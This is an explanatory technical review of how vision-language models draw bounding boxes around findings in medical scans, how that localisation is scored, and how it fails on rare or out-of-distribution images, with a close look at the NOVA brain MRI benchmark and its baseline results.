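# Vision-Language Models on Rare and Unfamiliar Medical Images: Instability, Localisation Failures and Benchmarks

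## How a vision-language model marks a finding on a scan

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input. Most VLMs answer in text. Given a brain scan and an instruction to find anything abnormal, many current models can write the coordinates of a rectangle around the suspicious area. This rectangle is called a bounding box, and marking where a finding lies in this way is called localisation. VLMs do it fairly well on everyday photographs, but on medical scans they often put the box in the wrong place, especially when the disease is rare. Bercea, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that most medical errors come from not seeing the abnormality at all, so *NOVA*, their test set of rare conditions on brain MRI, treats localisation as a separate task.

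### From pixels to coordinates

In *Dynamic Decision Learning*, a study of rare brain diseases, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) began by giving Qwen2.5-VL this request: "Return bounding boxes of any abnormal areas as JSON format". JSON is a text notation for structured data. The model should reply with either "no target" or a list in which each entry holds four numbers and a label. Qwen2.5-VL is an openly available model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Bercea and colleagues tested it too.

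Suppose the scan is a single greyscale slice of 480 by 480 pixels, the format of the NOVA images. A lesion fills a square 60 pixels wide whose top left corner is 300 pixels from the left edge and 180 from the top.

According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen Team, the software first resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels. Here, each 480-pixel side becomes 476 pixels. The vision encoder, the part of the network that processes pixels, cuts the image into 1,156 patches, each 14 pixels square, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers. Its 32 layers then mix information between patches. To save computation, 28 of those layers mix information only within windows at most 112 pixels wide, while the other four mix it across the whole image. Qwen2.5-VL can therefore compare distant parts of the slice, such as the two halves of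 the brain, only in those four layers or later, in the language model.

The connector, called a merger in the Qwen documents, then joins each block of four neighbouring patches and converts it into one vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The slice is now a 17 by 17 grid of 289 vectors. Each vector represents a square 28 pixels wide, so the lesion spans little more than two squares in each direction.

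In the Qwen2.5-VL design, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the image vectors then sit alongside those of the written request in the language model's context, where they have no special status. The language model predicts the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit), adds it to the text and predicts again.

*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) notes that Qwen2.5-VL splits a coordinate such as 1921 into separate digits, so it writes the box one digit at a time. A perfect reply for the lesion would give the left, top, right and bottom edges as 300, 180, 360 and 240. Each token depends on the coordinates already written, as *ReferFlow* (2026) explains, so if the model gets the left edge wrong, that error is part of the input when it predicts the right edge.

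Qwen3-VL has the same three parts but writes coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). On that scale, the same box becomes 625, 375, 750, 500. Writing boxes as tokens goes back at least to *Pix2seq* (2021), which treated object detection as a language task and described every object in five tokens. Radiology has adopted this approach too. The model in *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) learns to predict boxes entirely through the penalty for predicting the wrong text.

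That penalty poorly reflects how far the box is from its correct position. If the correct left edge is 300 and the model writes 299, the box is off by one pixel, but all three digits are wrong. Jiang and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes exact placement hard to learn. They also attribute duplicate boxes and missed objects to a weakness in the usual training. The model always continues from the correct coordinates during training, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

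### When a box counts as correct

The standard measure of a predicted box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for boxes that match exactly.

If the model places its box 15 pixels too far right and 15 too far down, about half the width of one square in the 17 by 17 grid, the two boxes overlap in an area of 45 by 45 pixels, or 2,025. Together they cover 3,600 + 3,600 − 2,025 = 5,175 pixels, so the IoU is 2,025 / 5,175, or 0.39. The same error would lower the IoU much less for a large lesion and much more for a small one.

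| Width of lesion and box | Shared area | Total area covered | IoU | Correct at 0.30? | Correct at 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 225 | 1,575 | 0.14 | No | No |
| 60 pixels | 2,025 | 5,175 | 0.39 | Yes | No |
| 120 pixels | 11,025 | 17,775 | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |

Evaluators set an IoU threshold, often 0.5, to decide whether a predicted box is correct. A box that reaches the threshold is a true positive, and one that falls short is a false positive. A lesion without a matching box is a false negative. Matching is usually one to one, as in the medical benchmark in *LocAnyMed* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), so a second box on the same lesion counts as a false positive however well it fits.

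These rules penalise near misses heavily. At a threshold of 0.5, the displaced box on the 60-pixel lesion counts as both a false alarm and a missed lesion, although a radiologist who looked at it would find the lesion at once. A box on the opposite side of the brain is scored the same way. A low score at one threshold therefore cannot show whether a model marked the wrong place or drew its boxes loosely, so it helps to have results at several thresholds.

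Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true findings that a predicted box matches. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high.

### Detectors, confidence and heat maps

Before VLMs, dedicated detectors located objects in images, and they often still do. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about litter and recycling rather than medicine, defines the main types. A closed-set detector predicts only the classes fixed during training and needs labelled boxes for each. An open-vocabulary detector takes class names as text at the time of use. Both compute box edges directly as numbers, and their training usually penalises larger geometric errors more heavily.

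A fixed list of classes suits common diseases better than rare ones, because somebody has to collect and label examples of every class. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) reports that a standard detector was fairly competitive on a chest X-ray collection with 8 disease classes but struggled on one with 154. A VLM accepts a prompt such as "any abnormal areas" without needing a predefined class for it.

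Writing boxes as text makes them only somewhat worse on everyday photographs. Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches on COCO, a standard collection with 80 kinds of object. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL reached an F1 of 64 per cent, against 69 for DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone, a strong closed-set detector. At 0.95, where a box must fit almost perfectly, the figures were 13 and 21. So the text format seems to make boxes fit less tightly, but it can hardly explain by itself why a model boxes dogs correctly but misses a lesion altogether.

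Whether a trained detector or a general VLM does better on medical images depends on where the images come from. Wang and colleagues trained several detectors on about 194,000 medical records (CT, ultrasound, X-ray and optical images such as colonoscopy, but no MRI) and tested general VLMs without any such training. The VLMs' scores fell less on images from new sources, but they started much lower. On held-out images from the same sources, the best closed-set detector had an F1 of 83 per cent at the 0.5 threshold, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had 36 per cent. On images from new sources, the detector fell to 1.4 per cent and Qwen3-VL to 26 per cent. The detector's results on new sources varied widely around that average, from 82 per cent on colon polyps to exactly zero on ultrasound and X-ray.

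Detectors also attach a confidence score to every box, and the most common measure in this field, average precision (AP), depends on it. The evaluator sorts all the boxes in the test set from most to least confident and recalculates precision and recall after each one. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, suppose a test set has three lesions and a detector returns four boxes, of which the first and third in the ranking are correct. Precision is 1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, and the third lesion contributes 0 because no box matches it, so AP is (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3, or 0.56. Reversing the ranking lowers AP to 0.33, although the boxes are the same. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes, and the 50 in a label such as mAP@50 is the IoU threshold in per cent.

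A VLM that writes only coordinates gives no confidence scores for ranking its boxes. Bekhouche and colleagues conclude that AP is undefined for such a model and report precision, recall and F1 instead. Many papers on medical VLMs still report mAP, so someone had to choose the scores. The baseline in *DetPO* (2026) simply gives every box a confidence of 1.0 and leaves the order of the ties to the scoring software. The same study obtained a higher mAP with scores drawn from Qwen3-VL's token probabilities.

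The area under the curve can be calculated in more than one way. *GAZE* (2026), which tests models on NOVA, samples the curve at eleven fixed levels of recall because NOVA's scoring code is not public. It warns that its figures may not be strictly comparable with others. In the example above, that method gives 0.55 rather than 0.56, so small differences in mAP between papers deserve little weight.

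One family of VLMs, based on the design of OpenAI's CLIP, matches images with phrases instead of writing text. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for a phrase such as "pneumonia", and the product of the two vectors is a similarity score. This score is enough to recognise a disease but not to locate it. In *XBENCH*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) therefore produced a heat map, either by comparing the phrase with separate parts of a chest X-ray or by using the model's internal attention weights. They then set a cut-off and treated every pixel above it as part of the predicted region.

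The outline depends heavily on the choice of cut-off, so Luo and colleagues also tried cut-offs in steps of 0.01 and reported the best. They also used a looser test, the pointing game, which a model passes if the hottest pixel in its heat map lies inside the true region. The strongest of their seven models passed this test in 84 per cent of pneumonia cases but outlined the regions poorly, with an average IoU of only 0.36 even at the best cut-off.

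### Frozen models and the single pass

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large VLM has billions of them. Freezing a network, or part of it, means holding its weights fixed. In the first stage of training Qwen3-VL, for example, its developers updated only the connector and kept the vision encoder and the language model frozen. In work on rare disease, a frozen model is usually a complete VLM used without changing its weights for the task.

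The main reason to avoid retraining is a shortage of labels. Li and colleagues note that retraining requires expert annotations for each disease, imaging protocol and place of use. For a condition that a hospital sees once in several years, those annotations do not exist, and producing them takes specialists' time. Sometimes users cannot retrain the model because a company keeps its weights private, as with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was among the models Bercea and colleagues tested.

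A frozen model does not learn from the hospital's own scans, so they cannot fill gaps in what it learned about a disease in training. The user can still change the wording of the request, the image and the number of times the model runs.

A vision-language model normally runs once per request, which is called single-pass inference. The encoder processes the image once, the language model writes its tokens one after another, and the reply ends. The model does not then check whether the area inside the box contains a lesion. It computes a probability for every digit, but this measures how likely the digit is to follow the preceding text, not how well the box fits. Repeating the request unchanged does not help either, because with random sampling switched off, the model should return the same box whether or not it is correct.

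Li and colleagues contrast single-pass inference with clinical practice, where doctors compare several views and go back to a finding before they commit to it. They call it "fundamentally unreliable" for rare conditions because, they argue, it cannot separate a real signal from noise. How far this strong claim holds depends on how many wrong boxes move when the image or the request changes a little. It is clearer that one box, without a score or a second reading, gives the user no way to tell a good answer from a bad one except to examine the scan.

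### Naming, locating and grounding

Naming a disease and locating it are separate tasks. A model asked to box "any abnormal areas" can mark a tumour correctly without identifying its type. Models also sometimes name a disease without locating it, and some tests allow this. NOVA's diagnosis task gives the model the patient's history and an expert's written description of the image, so a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the model could have located the lesion. *GAZE* is stricter because it asks for the box, the description and the diagnosis together, without providing the expert's description.

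An answer is grounded when it is based on the part of the image that supports it. A model could draw a perfect box around a lesion and still take its diagnosis from the patient's age and symptoms. The diagnosis might be right, but it would not be grounded. Researchers use the term loosely. Li and colleagues write of "abnormality grounding" and Wang and colleagues of "medical visual grounding". Both measure localisation, which is necessary for grounding but does not establish that the diagnosis is based on the marked region.

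Luo and colleagues found that CLIP-type models that were better at recognising chest findings were also better at pointing to them, with an R² of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect fit). But this correlation compares the models' average performance, so it cannot show whether a model that named a finding correctly on a particular scan also marked the right place.

Medical training does not guarantee good boxes either. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) tested four leading general VLMs, two medical VLMs and an open-vocabulary detector on 418 localisation examples from SLAKE, a collection of medical images with questions. A baseline that placed a box in the centre of every image, regardless of its content, had an average IoU of 0.10. None of the seven models, used as supplied, did meaningfully better.

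## What counts as an unfamiliar medical image

Researchers call a medical image out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from a model's training data. The term covers scans from a new scanner, collections with an unusual mix of diseases, diseases missing from the training data, and blurred or noisy images. These have different causes and remedies, so a low score on an OOD test set is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds the set contains.

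### Four kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y the disease it shows, with "healthy" as one possible value. Then p(y) is the frequency of each disease, and p(x|y), read "p of x given y", describes what images of that disease look like and how common each appearance is. The overall distribution of images combines the two:

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y), summed over all values of y.

A change in p(y) or p(x|y) therefore normally changes p(x) too. "Out of distribution" literally means only that p(x) has changed and does not specify the cause.

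| Kind of shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance | Same | Different | A new scanner or protocol |
| Changed disease frequencies | Different | Same | A screening clinic instead of a cancer centre |
| Disease absent from training | Zero in training, above zero in use | No training examples | A newly discovered condition |
| Degraded image | Same | Different, with information lost | Blur because the patient moved |

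Much of the vocabulary comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019). Its example is a team that develops a brain tumour model on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI scanner, mostly of older patients, and then uses it in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners. The difference in image quality is called acquisition shift. The patients' ages also differ, and with them brain size and the frequency of each tumour type.

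When only disease frequencies change, the right answer for an image can change even though the image looks the same. Suppose an image is 20 times as likely to come from a patient with a tumour as from a healthy person. If half the patients in the training data had tumours, the probability of a tumour given that image is 95 per cent. In a screening programme where 1 person in 100 has a tumour, it is 17 per cent. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this label shift and notes that the usual correction is to reweight the predictions by the new frequencies. This requires an estimate of those frequencies but no new images.

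Reweighting fails for a disease that was absent from training. The correction factor is the disease's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, and the training frequency is zero. More fundamentally, the model never learned what the disease looks like, so it has nothing to reweight. It might still detect that something is abnormal.

Degradation changes p(x|y), just as a new scanner does, but it deserves its own category because it can destroy the evidence. A model could in principle learn to read images from an unfamiliar scanner perfectly, but no model can recover a small lesion that noise has completely hidden. Degradation is also easier to study, since an experimenter can blur a clean image and compare the model's answers to the two versions.

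Papers name these shifts differently. Strictly, covariate shift means that p(x) changes while the probability of each disease given the image stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also counts the arrival of a new pandemic disease as covariate shift. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any change that keeps the disease label, including a switch from X-ray to CT. One of its tests treats colon tissue as a covariate-shifted version of lung tissue, because both can contain adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer.

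### Hard cases

A meningioma, a common brain tumour, may look unfamiliar on an MRI sequence that radiologists seldom use for it. This is a change in appearance, since the disease is as common as before. The image may be further from the training data than a rare disease on a standard sequence. Training on more meningiomas on standard sequences would probably help little, but training on more scans of the unusual sequence might help, even if they showed other diseases.

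A rare disease that looks like a common one poses the opposite problem. The image looks familiar and lies where p(x) is high. Suppose that for every patient with the rare disease there are 999 with the common one, and that their scans are indistinguishable. A model that always names the common disease is right 99.9 per cent of the time but wrong for every patient with the rare one. No method that uses only the image can be more accurate. Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) single out unknown diseases that resemble known ones as a challenge for OOD detection. Localisation may still be easy, because a box around the lesion is correct whichever disease caused it.

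The formulas cannot separate a change in the scanner from a change in the disease. If the training data held small, early tumours and the test data hold large, late ones, p(x|y) changes even if the scanner is the same. *RadEdit* (2023) calls this manifestation shift. Castro and colleagues separate it from acquisition shift by adding a variable, z, for the patient's true anatomy. The disease determines p(z|y), and the scanner determines p(x|z). Standardising image brightness may undo some of the scanner's effect, but it cannot remove differences in tumour size or stage. Unusual anatomy unrelated to the disease can also make an image unfamiliar.

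A new hospital usually brings several shifts at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) notes that two standard chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, differ in both technology and patient population, so a drop in accuracy between them cannot be attributed to the scanners alone. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) isolates single shifts by resampling. It changes only the disease frequencies by drawing test sets with chosen proportions of each label. It changes the equipment by varying the mix of images from the two scanners in PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray collection. The two scanners may have served different kinds of patient, so this second method may not isolate the equipment shift completely.

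Localisation adds a complication because the correct answer is a box that somebody drew. Castro and colleagues point out that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to imitate that annotation process. If the experts who label a test set draw looser boxes, or include the swelling around a tumour, IoU will fall even though no image is unfamiliar.

### Rare in the population, the benchmark or the training data

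A disease's frequency differs between the population, a benchmark and the model's training data, and papers on rare disease do not always specify which of these "rare" refers to.

Sadman, Zulkernine and Kwan (2025) call pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) a rare class in *Interpreting Biomedical VLMs on High-Imbalance Out-of-Distributions*. It is rare in a collection of chest X-rays from Indiana University, where only 20 images show it and 2,400 show no finding, but emergency doctors treat it regularly. A disease can also be common in a test set and very rare in the population, because benchmarks such as NOVA gather conditions that most radiologists seldom see.

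The way patients enter a collection also distorts the frequencies. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin lesions with a laboratory diagnosis. Doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a collection of biopsied lesions contains too few of the harmless ones that most people have.

For a VLM, how often a kind of image appears in the training data matters most and is hardest to find out. BiomedCLIP, the model that Sadman and colleagues tested, learned from 15 million image-text pairs from biomedical articles. Journals publish case reports because the cases are unusual, so some rare diseases may be better represented in those articles than in a hospital archive. Sadman and colleagues count the Indiana X-rays as OOD because BiomedCLIP was not trained on them, though images that are new to a model can still closely resemble its training data.

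Even with public models, it can be unclear which images were in the training data. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, ran the chest X-ray model CXR-CLIP on CheXpert as a reference point. They warn against reading its score as performance on unseen data, because some published versions of the model were trained on CheXpert. Outsiders cannot check the training data of a closed commercial model at all. A rare disease is more likely than a common one to be missing from that data, but rarity alone does not prove that it is.

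### Flagging an unfamiliar image and reading it correctly

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging an image as unfamiliar, for example so that a doctor reads it instead. OOD generalisation means answering correctly on such an image. A model can succeed at either one and fail at the other. Failing at both is dangerous because the model gives a wrong answer and the image is not flagged.

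Ju and colleagues tested detection with CLIP-type models, which match images with phrases. For their eye test, the familiar images were standard photographs of the retina, either normal or with diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes. Three other sets played the part of unfamiliar images:

- standard photographs of two other diseases, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration
- ultra-wide-field photographs, which cover much more of the retina, of normal eyes and diabetic retinopathy
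- everyday photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection.

The main detection method compares the image with the two familiar labels and converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. If the higher probability is low, the image counts as unfamiliar. Ju and colleagues measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50 per cent.

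| Model | Telling the two familiar classes apart | Flagging other diseases | Flagging ultra-wide-field images | Flagging everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (eye specialist) | 94.3 | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| UniMedCLIP (general medical) | 79.6 | 69.2 | 95.9 | 82.8 |
| Meta CLIP (general) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 99.8 |

FLAIR recognised diabetic retinopathy very well but was close to chance at flagging another disease. Its result on ultra-wide-field images was below 50, which means it tended to rate them as more familiar than the standard photographs. Meta CLIP could not distinguish diseased retinas from normal ones, but it flagged everyday photographs almost perfectly.

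FLAIR's 42.4 is less alarming than it looks, because an ultra-wide-field image of diabetic retinopathy still shows diabetic retinopathy, so a high probability for that label may be correct. Failing to flag such an image does harm only if the diagnosis is wrong, and Ju and colleagues did not report how often FLAIR diagnosed these images correctly. Failing to flag glaucoma is worse, because both of the labels FLAIR can choose from are wrong.

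The test of other diseases is also weaker than a test of diseases absent from training. Glaucoma counts as unfamiliar because it is not one of the two available labels, but the design does not exclude it from FLAIR's training data.

Part of the weakness comes from the scoring method rather than the network. When Ju and colleagues replaced the plain disease names with detailed descriptions written by GPT-4o, FLAIR's AUROC on the ultra-wide-field images rose from 42.4 to 87.7 with the same weights. But in the chest test, similar descriptions lowered UniMedCLIP's AUROC on everyday photographs from 62.9 to 35.1.

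*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) improved detection without special descriptions. Its method collects the image vectors of confident predictions as images arrive, averages them for each class, and measures how far each new image lies from the nearest average. It then combines this distance with the original score. On the same eye benchmark, the AUROC for detecting changed appearance rose from 42.4 to 66.3, and for detecting other diseases from 53.9 to 62.7. FLAIR's vectors therefore contained information about the unusual camera that the original score did not use. At an AUROC of 66.3, the method still ranks a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order about a third of the time.

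Das and colleagues contrast this aim with methods that adapt a VLM during use so that it can accept shifted images instead of flagging them. Accepting a scan from a new scanner is usually better if the model can read it, but flagging is the only safe response when the scan shows a disease outside the list of possible answers.

It is unclear how far these results generalise. Ju and colleagues published their study at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, where a reviewer objected that it covered few domains and classes and that no outside expert had checked how realistic the shifts were. They replied that they had consulted medical experts when choosing the scenarios. Both studies used eye photographs, chest images and tissue slides, but neither included brain MRI or tested a model that writes bounding boxes.

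### An experiment with degraded images

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 40 kinds of image alteration. Twelve apply to any image, such as noise, blur, compression and rotation. The other 28 imitate faults of particular equipment, such as ghosting in MRI or streaks from metal implants in CT. Cui and colleagues set up to five strengths for each alteration by measuring structural similarity to the original image, which ranges from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest strength to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe.

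In the localisation test, a box was correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was at least 0.5. MedGemma, Google's open medical VLM, was correct in 65.4 per cent of cases on clean images and 22.3 per cent on altered ones. A newer version, MedGemma-1.5, fell from 69.2 to 29.0 per cent. Captions hardly changed, and MedGemma's score on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with a reference text, fell by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

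The experiment doesn't establish that locating a finding is much more fragile than describing it, because the two tasks used different versions of MedGemma. Cui and colleagues used the original model for captions but fine-tuned it to write bounding boxes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They attribute the fragility to the fine-tuning, but without a test of the untuned model on boxes, it is unclear how much of the fall comes from the training and how much from the task. BLEU can also miss a decline in captioning, since a generic caption can keep its score when the image gets worse.

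Their results for segmentation models, which outline a structure pixel by pixel, support their suspicion of LoRA. Models tuned with LoRA lost 0.048 in IoU on average, while models with all their weights retrained lost 0.025. But *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that low-rank adaptation with a few examples per class made a medical VLM more resistant to corrupted images. So LoRA does not always make a model fragile, and the training examples probably matter too.

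The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. Compression damaged localisation most, lowering the score by 32.9 points, yet MedGemma lost 43 points overall. Either the 22.3 per cent comes from the more severe levels, or the figure for compression averages over several models. Cui and colleagues report results at only one threshold, so many of the new errors could be near misses. They also do not say whether they moved the true boxes when they rotated or shifted an image. Unmoved boxes could not explain the whole fall, because compression and noise do not move the anatomy.

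The same study reports that the general models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash scored between 0 and 10 per cent on localisation. The study's conclusion that the task inherently requires special training does not follow from these scores, because the general models had no training on the task, while the medical models had learned the expected answer format from examples. Neither the paper nor its project page includes the prompt, so a reader cannot tell whether the general models were told which coordinate system to use.

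If a model wrote its boxes on a scale from 0 to 1,000, as Qwen3-VL does, and the scoring software expected pixels, even a perfect box could fall outside the image and get an IoU of 0. The low scores may reflect poor localisation, a format mismatch or both. Qwen3-VL did much better in Wang and colleagues' test, on different medical images and also without special training, which suggests that near-total failure is not inevitable.

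### An experiment with a change of source

Bouaziz and colleagues trained image classifiers on ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, and tested them on CheXpert, from Stanford. The two collections share seven labels, including pneumonia and pneumothorax. All the classifiers used the same small network, ResNet-18, and started from one of two sets of weights, trained either on everyday photographs or on unlabelled chest X-rays.

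| Starting weights | Only the final classifier trained | Last block of the network trained too |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The numbers are AUROC scores on CheXpert, on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier exposure to chest X-rays seems to have helped, but Bouaziz and colleagues no longer had the results of individual runs, so they make no claim of statistical significance. The study gives no matching score on ChestX-ray14, so it shows how well the classifiers did on the new source but not how much their performance dropped. For localisation, Wang and colleagues measure performance on both the original and the new data.

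Bouaziz and colleagues also trained models to match X-rays with their reports, using PadChest, and then tested them on OpenI, the Indiana University collection. Given an OpenI image, the better model ranked the exact matching entry first among 6,800 candidates in 0.06 per cent of cases, about four times the rate of guessing. On PadChest, it did so in 0.15 per cent of cases, among 15,000 candidates. The model rarely found the match even on PadChest, so its failure on OpenI is weak evidence about the effect of changing the source. The test was also very strict, because several images can share the same report and only one entry counted as correct.

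Bouaziz and colleagues found that the networks retain some information about where an image came from. They froze the image encoders and trained a simple classifier on the resulting vectors, which could predict to some extent which folder of the OpenI collection each image belonged to. They call this source-proxy leakage, since the folders are only a stand-in for the hospital or scanner. If one source has more sick patients than another, a model can use such traces as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the shortcut fails when the source changes. The method that hid the traces best also reduced diagnostic performance the most.

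### An experiment with scarce labels

Sadman and colleagues tested BiomedCLIP on the Indiana X-rays in three ways. They used the model as supplied, trained only a new classifier on top of the frozen image encoder, and retrained the whole encoder. An automatic tool had assigned the 14 labels from the radiology reports.

| Label (number of images) | As supplied, F1 | New classifier only, F1 | Whole encoder retrained, F1 |
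|---|---|---|---|
| No finding (2,400) | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Enlarged heart (415) | 0.216 | 0.421 | 0.490 |
| Oedema (49) | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Consolidation (31) | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Pneumothorax (20) | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.000 |

Training helped with the common labels but not with the rarest. With a fifth of the images held back for testing, only about four would show a pneumothorax, so the differences in the bottom row mean very little.

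Sadman and colleagues found that BiomedCLIP as supplied assigned far too many labels, but its low F1 on pneumothorax in the first column does not show that pneumothorax was unfamiliar to it. The model had not been trained on this collection, so the imbalance among the collection's images cannot have affected the model, but it does affect the score. For example, a classifier that detects 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else has an F1 of 0.84 if half the patients have the disease. If 1 in 200 has it, false alarms far outnumber true cases and F1 falls to 0.07, although the classifier and the appearance of the disease are the same.

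Sadman and colleagues also compared heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction with a radiologist's markings on 15 X-rays. The original model's maps matched the markings closely, and the maps from the version with a new classifier were nearly as good. When they retrained the whole encoder, the maps often spread over irrelevant parts of the lungs, although this version had the best average F1. They judged the maps by eye, so this is only a hint that training on scarce labels can improve classification while making localisation worse.

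## How the NOVA benchmark tests localisation of rare brain conditions

Most published results on how well VLMs locate rare brain conditions come from one benchmark, NOVA. It consists of 906 brain MRI images covering 281 diagnoses, with 1,068 boxes that radiologists drew around the abnormalities. In the original 2025 localisation tests of three models, the best model found 406 of the abnormalities and drew 672 boxes that didn't match any abnormality. These results are poor, but how poor depends on how the radiologists drew their boxes, how the software scored the model's boxes, and what the model is compared with.

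### From teaching cases to agreed boxes

Bercea and colleagues took the images from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed online library of radiology teaching cases. They began with every neuroradiology case published after 6 July 2015, a cut-off they used to comply with the licence, then manually removed CT scans, spine MRI, clinical photographs and other unsuitable material. They did not select diseases by how common they are. NOVA contains many rare conditions probably because doctors tend to publish unusual cases.

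The images are horizontal, front-facing and side-on slices, taken with several MRI sequences (scanner settings that change how bright each tissue looks). They show tumours as well as vascular, inflammatory, metabolic, congenital and neurodegenerative disease. Bercea and colleagues did not crop the images or standardise their brightness, so differences between scanners and hospitals remain.

NOVA's 906 images cover only 281 diagnoses, so many images share a diagnosis, although Bercea and colleagues' dataset page states that each case has a unique one. According to *GAZE*, diagnoses with at most three images account for 36 per cent of the collection. The 906 images also have only 729 different expert captions, so some images probably come from the same patient. If so, NOVA contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

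Eight neuroradiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) drew the boxes, with two working independently on each case. Software paired their boxes by overlap and turned each pair with an IoU above 0.3 into a single agreed box. In 247 cases (27 per cent), the residents still disagreed, and a neuroradiologist with more than 15 years of experience decided.

Bercea and colleagues call the annotation "double-blinded", but this can only mean that the residents did not see each other's boxes, because both had read the full Eurorad description of the case. One example in their conference slides is a 15-year-old boy with seizures and limb spasms, whose image shows dark areas in the basal ganglia, deep in both halves of the brain. The caption adds that a CT scan had shown calcium there. A resident who has read this knows where to look, while a model in the localisation task has to find the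 abnormality from the MRI slice alone.

### Three tasks

In NOVA's localisation task, a model marks abnormalities with one or more boxes per image. The main measures are mAP at IoU thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, and mAP averaged over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Bercea and colleagues also count the abnormalities each model finds and the false boxes it draws.

In the description task, the model writes a short account of the image, and software compares its keywords with those in the expert's caption. The software scores words about the scan itself, such as "FLAIR" or "axial", separately from clinical words. The keywords must match exactly, so a model gets no credit for "bleeding" if the expert wrote "haemorrhage". Some captions contain facts that the image doesn't show, such as the result of the boy's CT scan. BLEU and METEOR, two standard measures of text similarity, supplement the keyword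 scores.

In the diagnosis task, the model receives the patient's history and the expert's caption and names the disease. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which its top-ranked answer is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share in which any of its five top-ranked answers is right. Because the answers are free text, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks whether each one means the same as the true diagnosis.

### The 2025 baselines

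| Model | Abnormalities found (of 1,068) | False boxes | mAP@30 | mAP@50 | Average mAP, 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 227 | 899 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 338 | 1,163 | 25.0 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 406 | 672 | 37.7 | 24.5 | 11.2 |

The counts in this table, from Bercea and colleagues, use the lenient threshold of 0.3. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed 62 per cent of the abnormalities and drew about five false boxes for every three correct ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew four false boxes for every correct one, or about one false box per image.

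Some of these boxes marked healthy anatomy. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL labelled an eye socket as a lesion. Eye sockets contain fat and fluid that look bright on many MRI sequences, which may be why the model mistook the socket for disease. Other boxes covered only part of the abnormality or missed it completely. Bercea and colleagues show examples of these errors but do not report how common each type is.

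In *Wasserstein-Aligned Localisation for VLM-Based Distributional OOD Detection in Medical Imaging*, Kainz, Mueller and colleagues (2026) attribute 35 per cent of their method's errors to lesions that cover less than 5 per cent of the image, and 28 per cent to diffuse disease without a clear edge. Only 15 per cent were false alarms on normal anatomy. Their method shows the model healthy scans for comparison, so the proportions may differ for a model that sees only the patient's image.

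The models' captions and diagnoses were also less varied than the experts'. The experts used 1,527 different words in their captions, while the models used between 437 and 647. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the correct diagnosis as their first answer in 22 to 24 per cent of cases, and among five answers in 35 to 38 per cent. Their answers covered only 26 to 32 per cent of the diagnoses in the collection.

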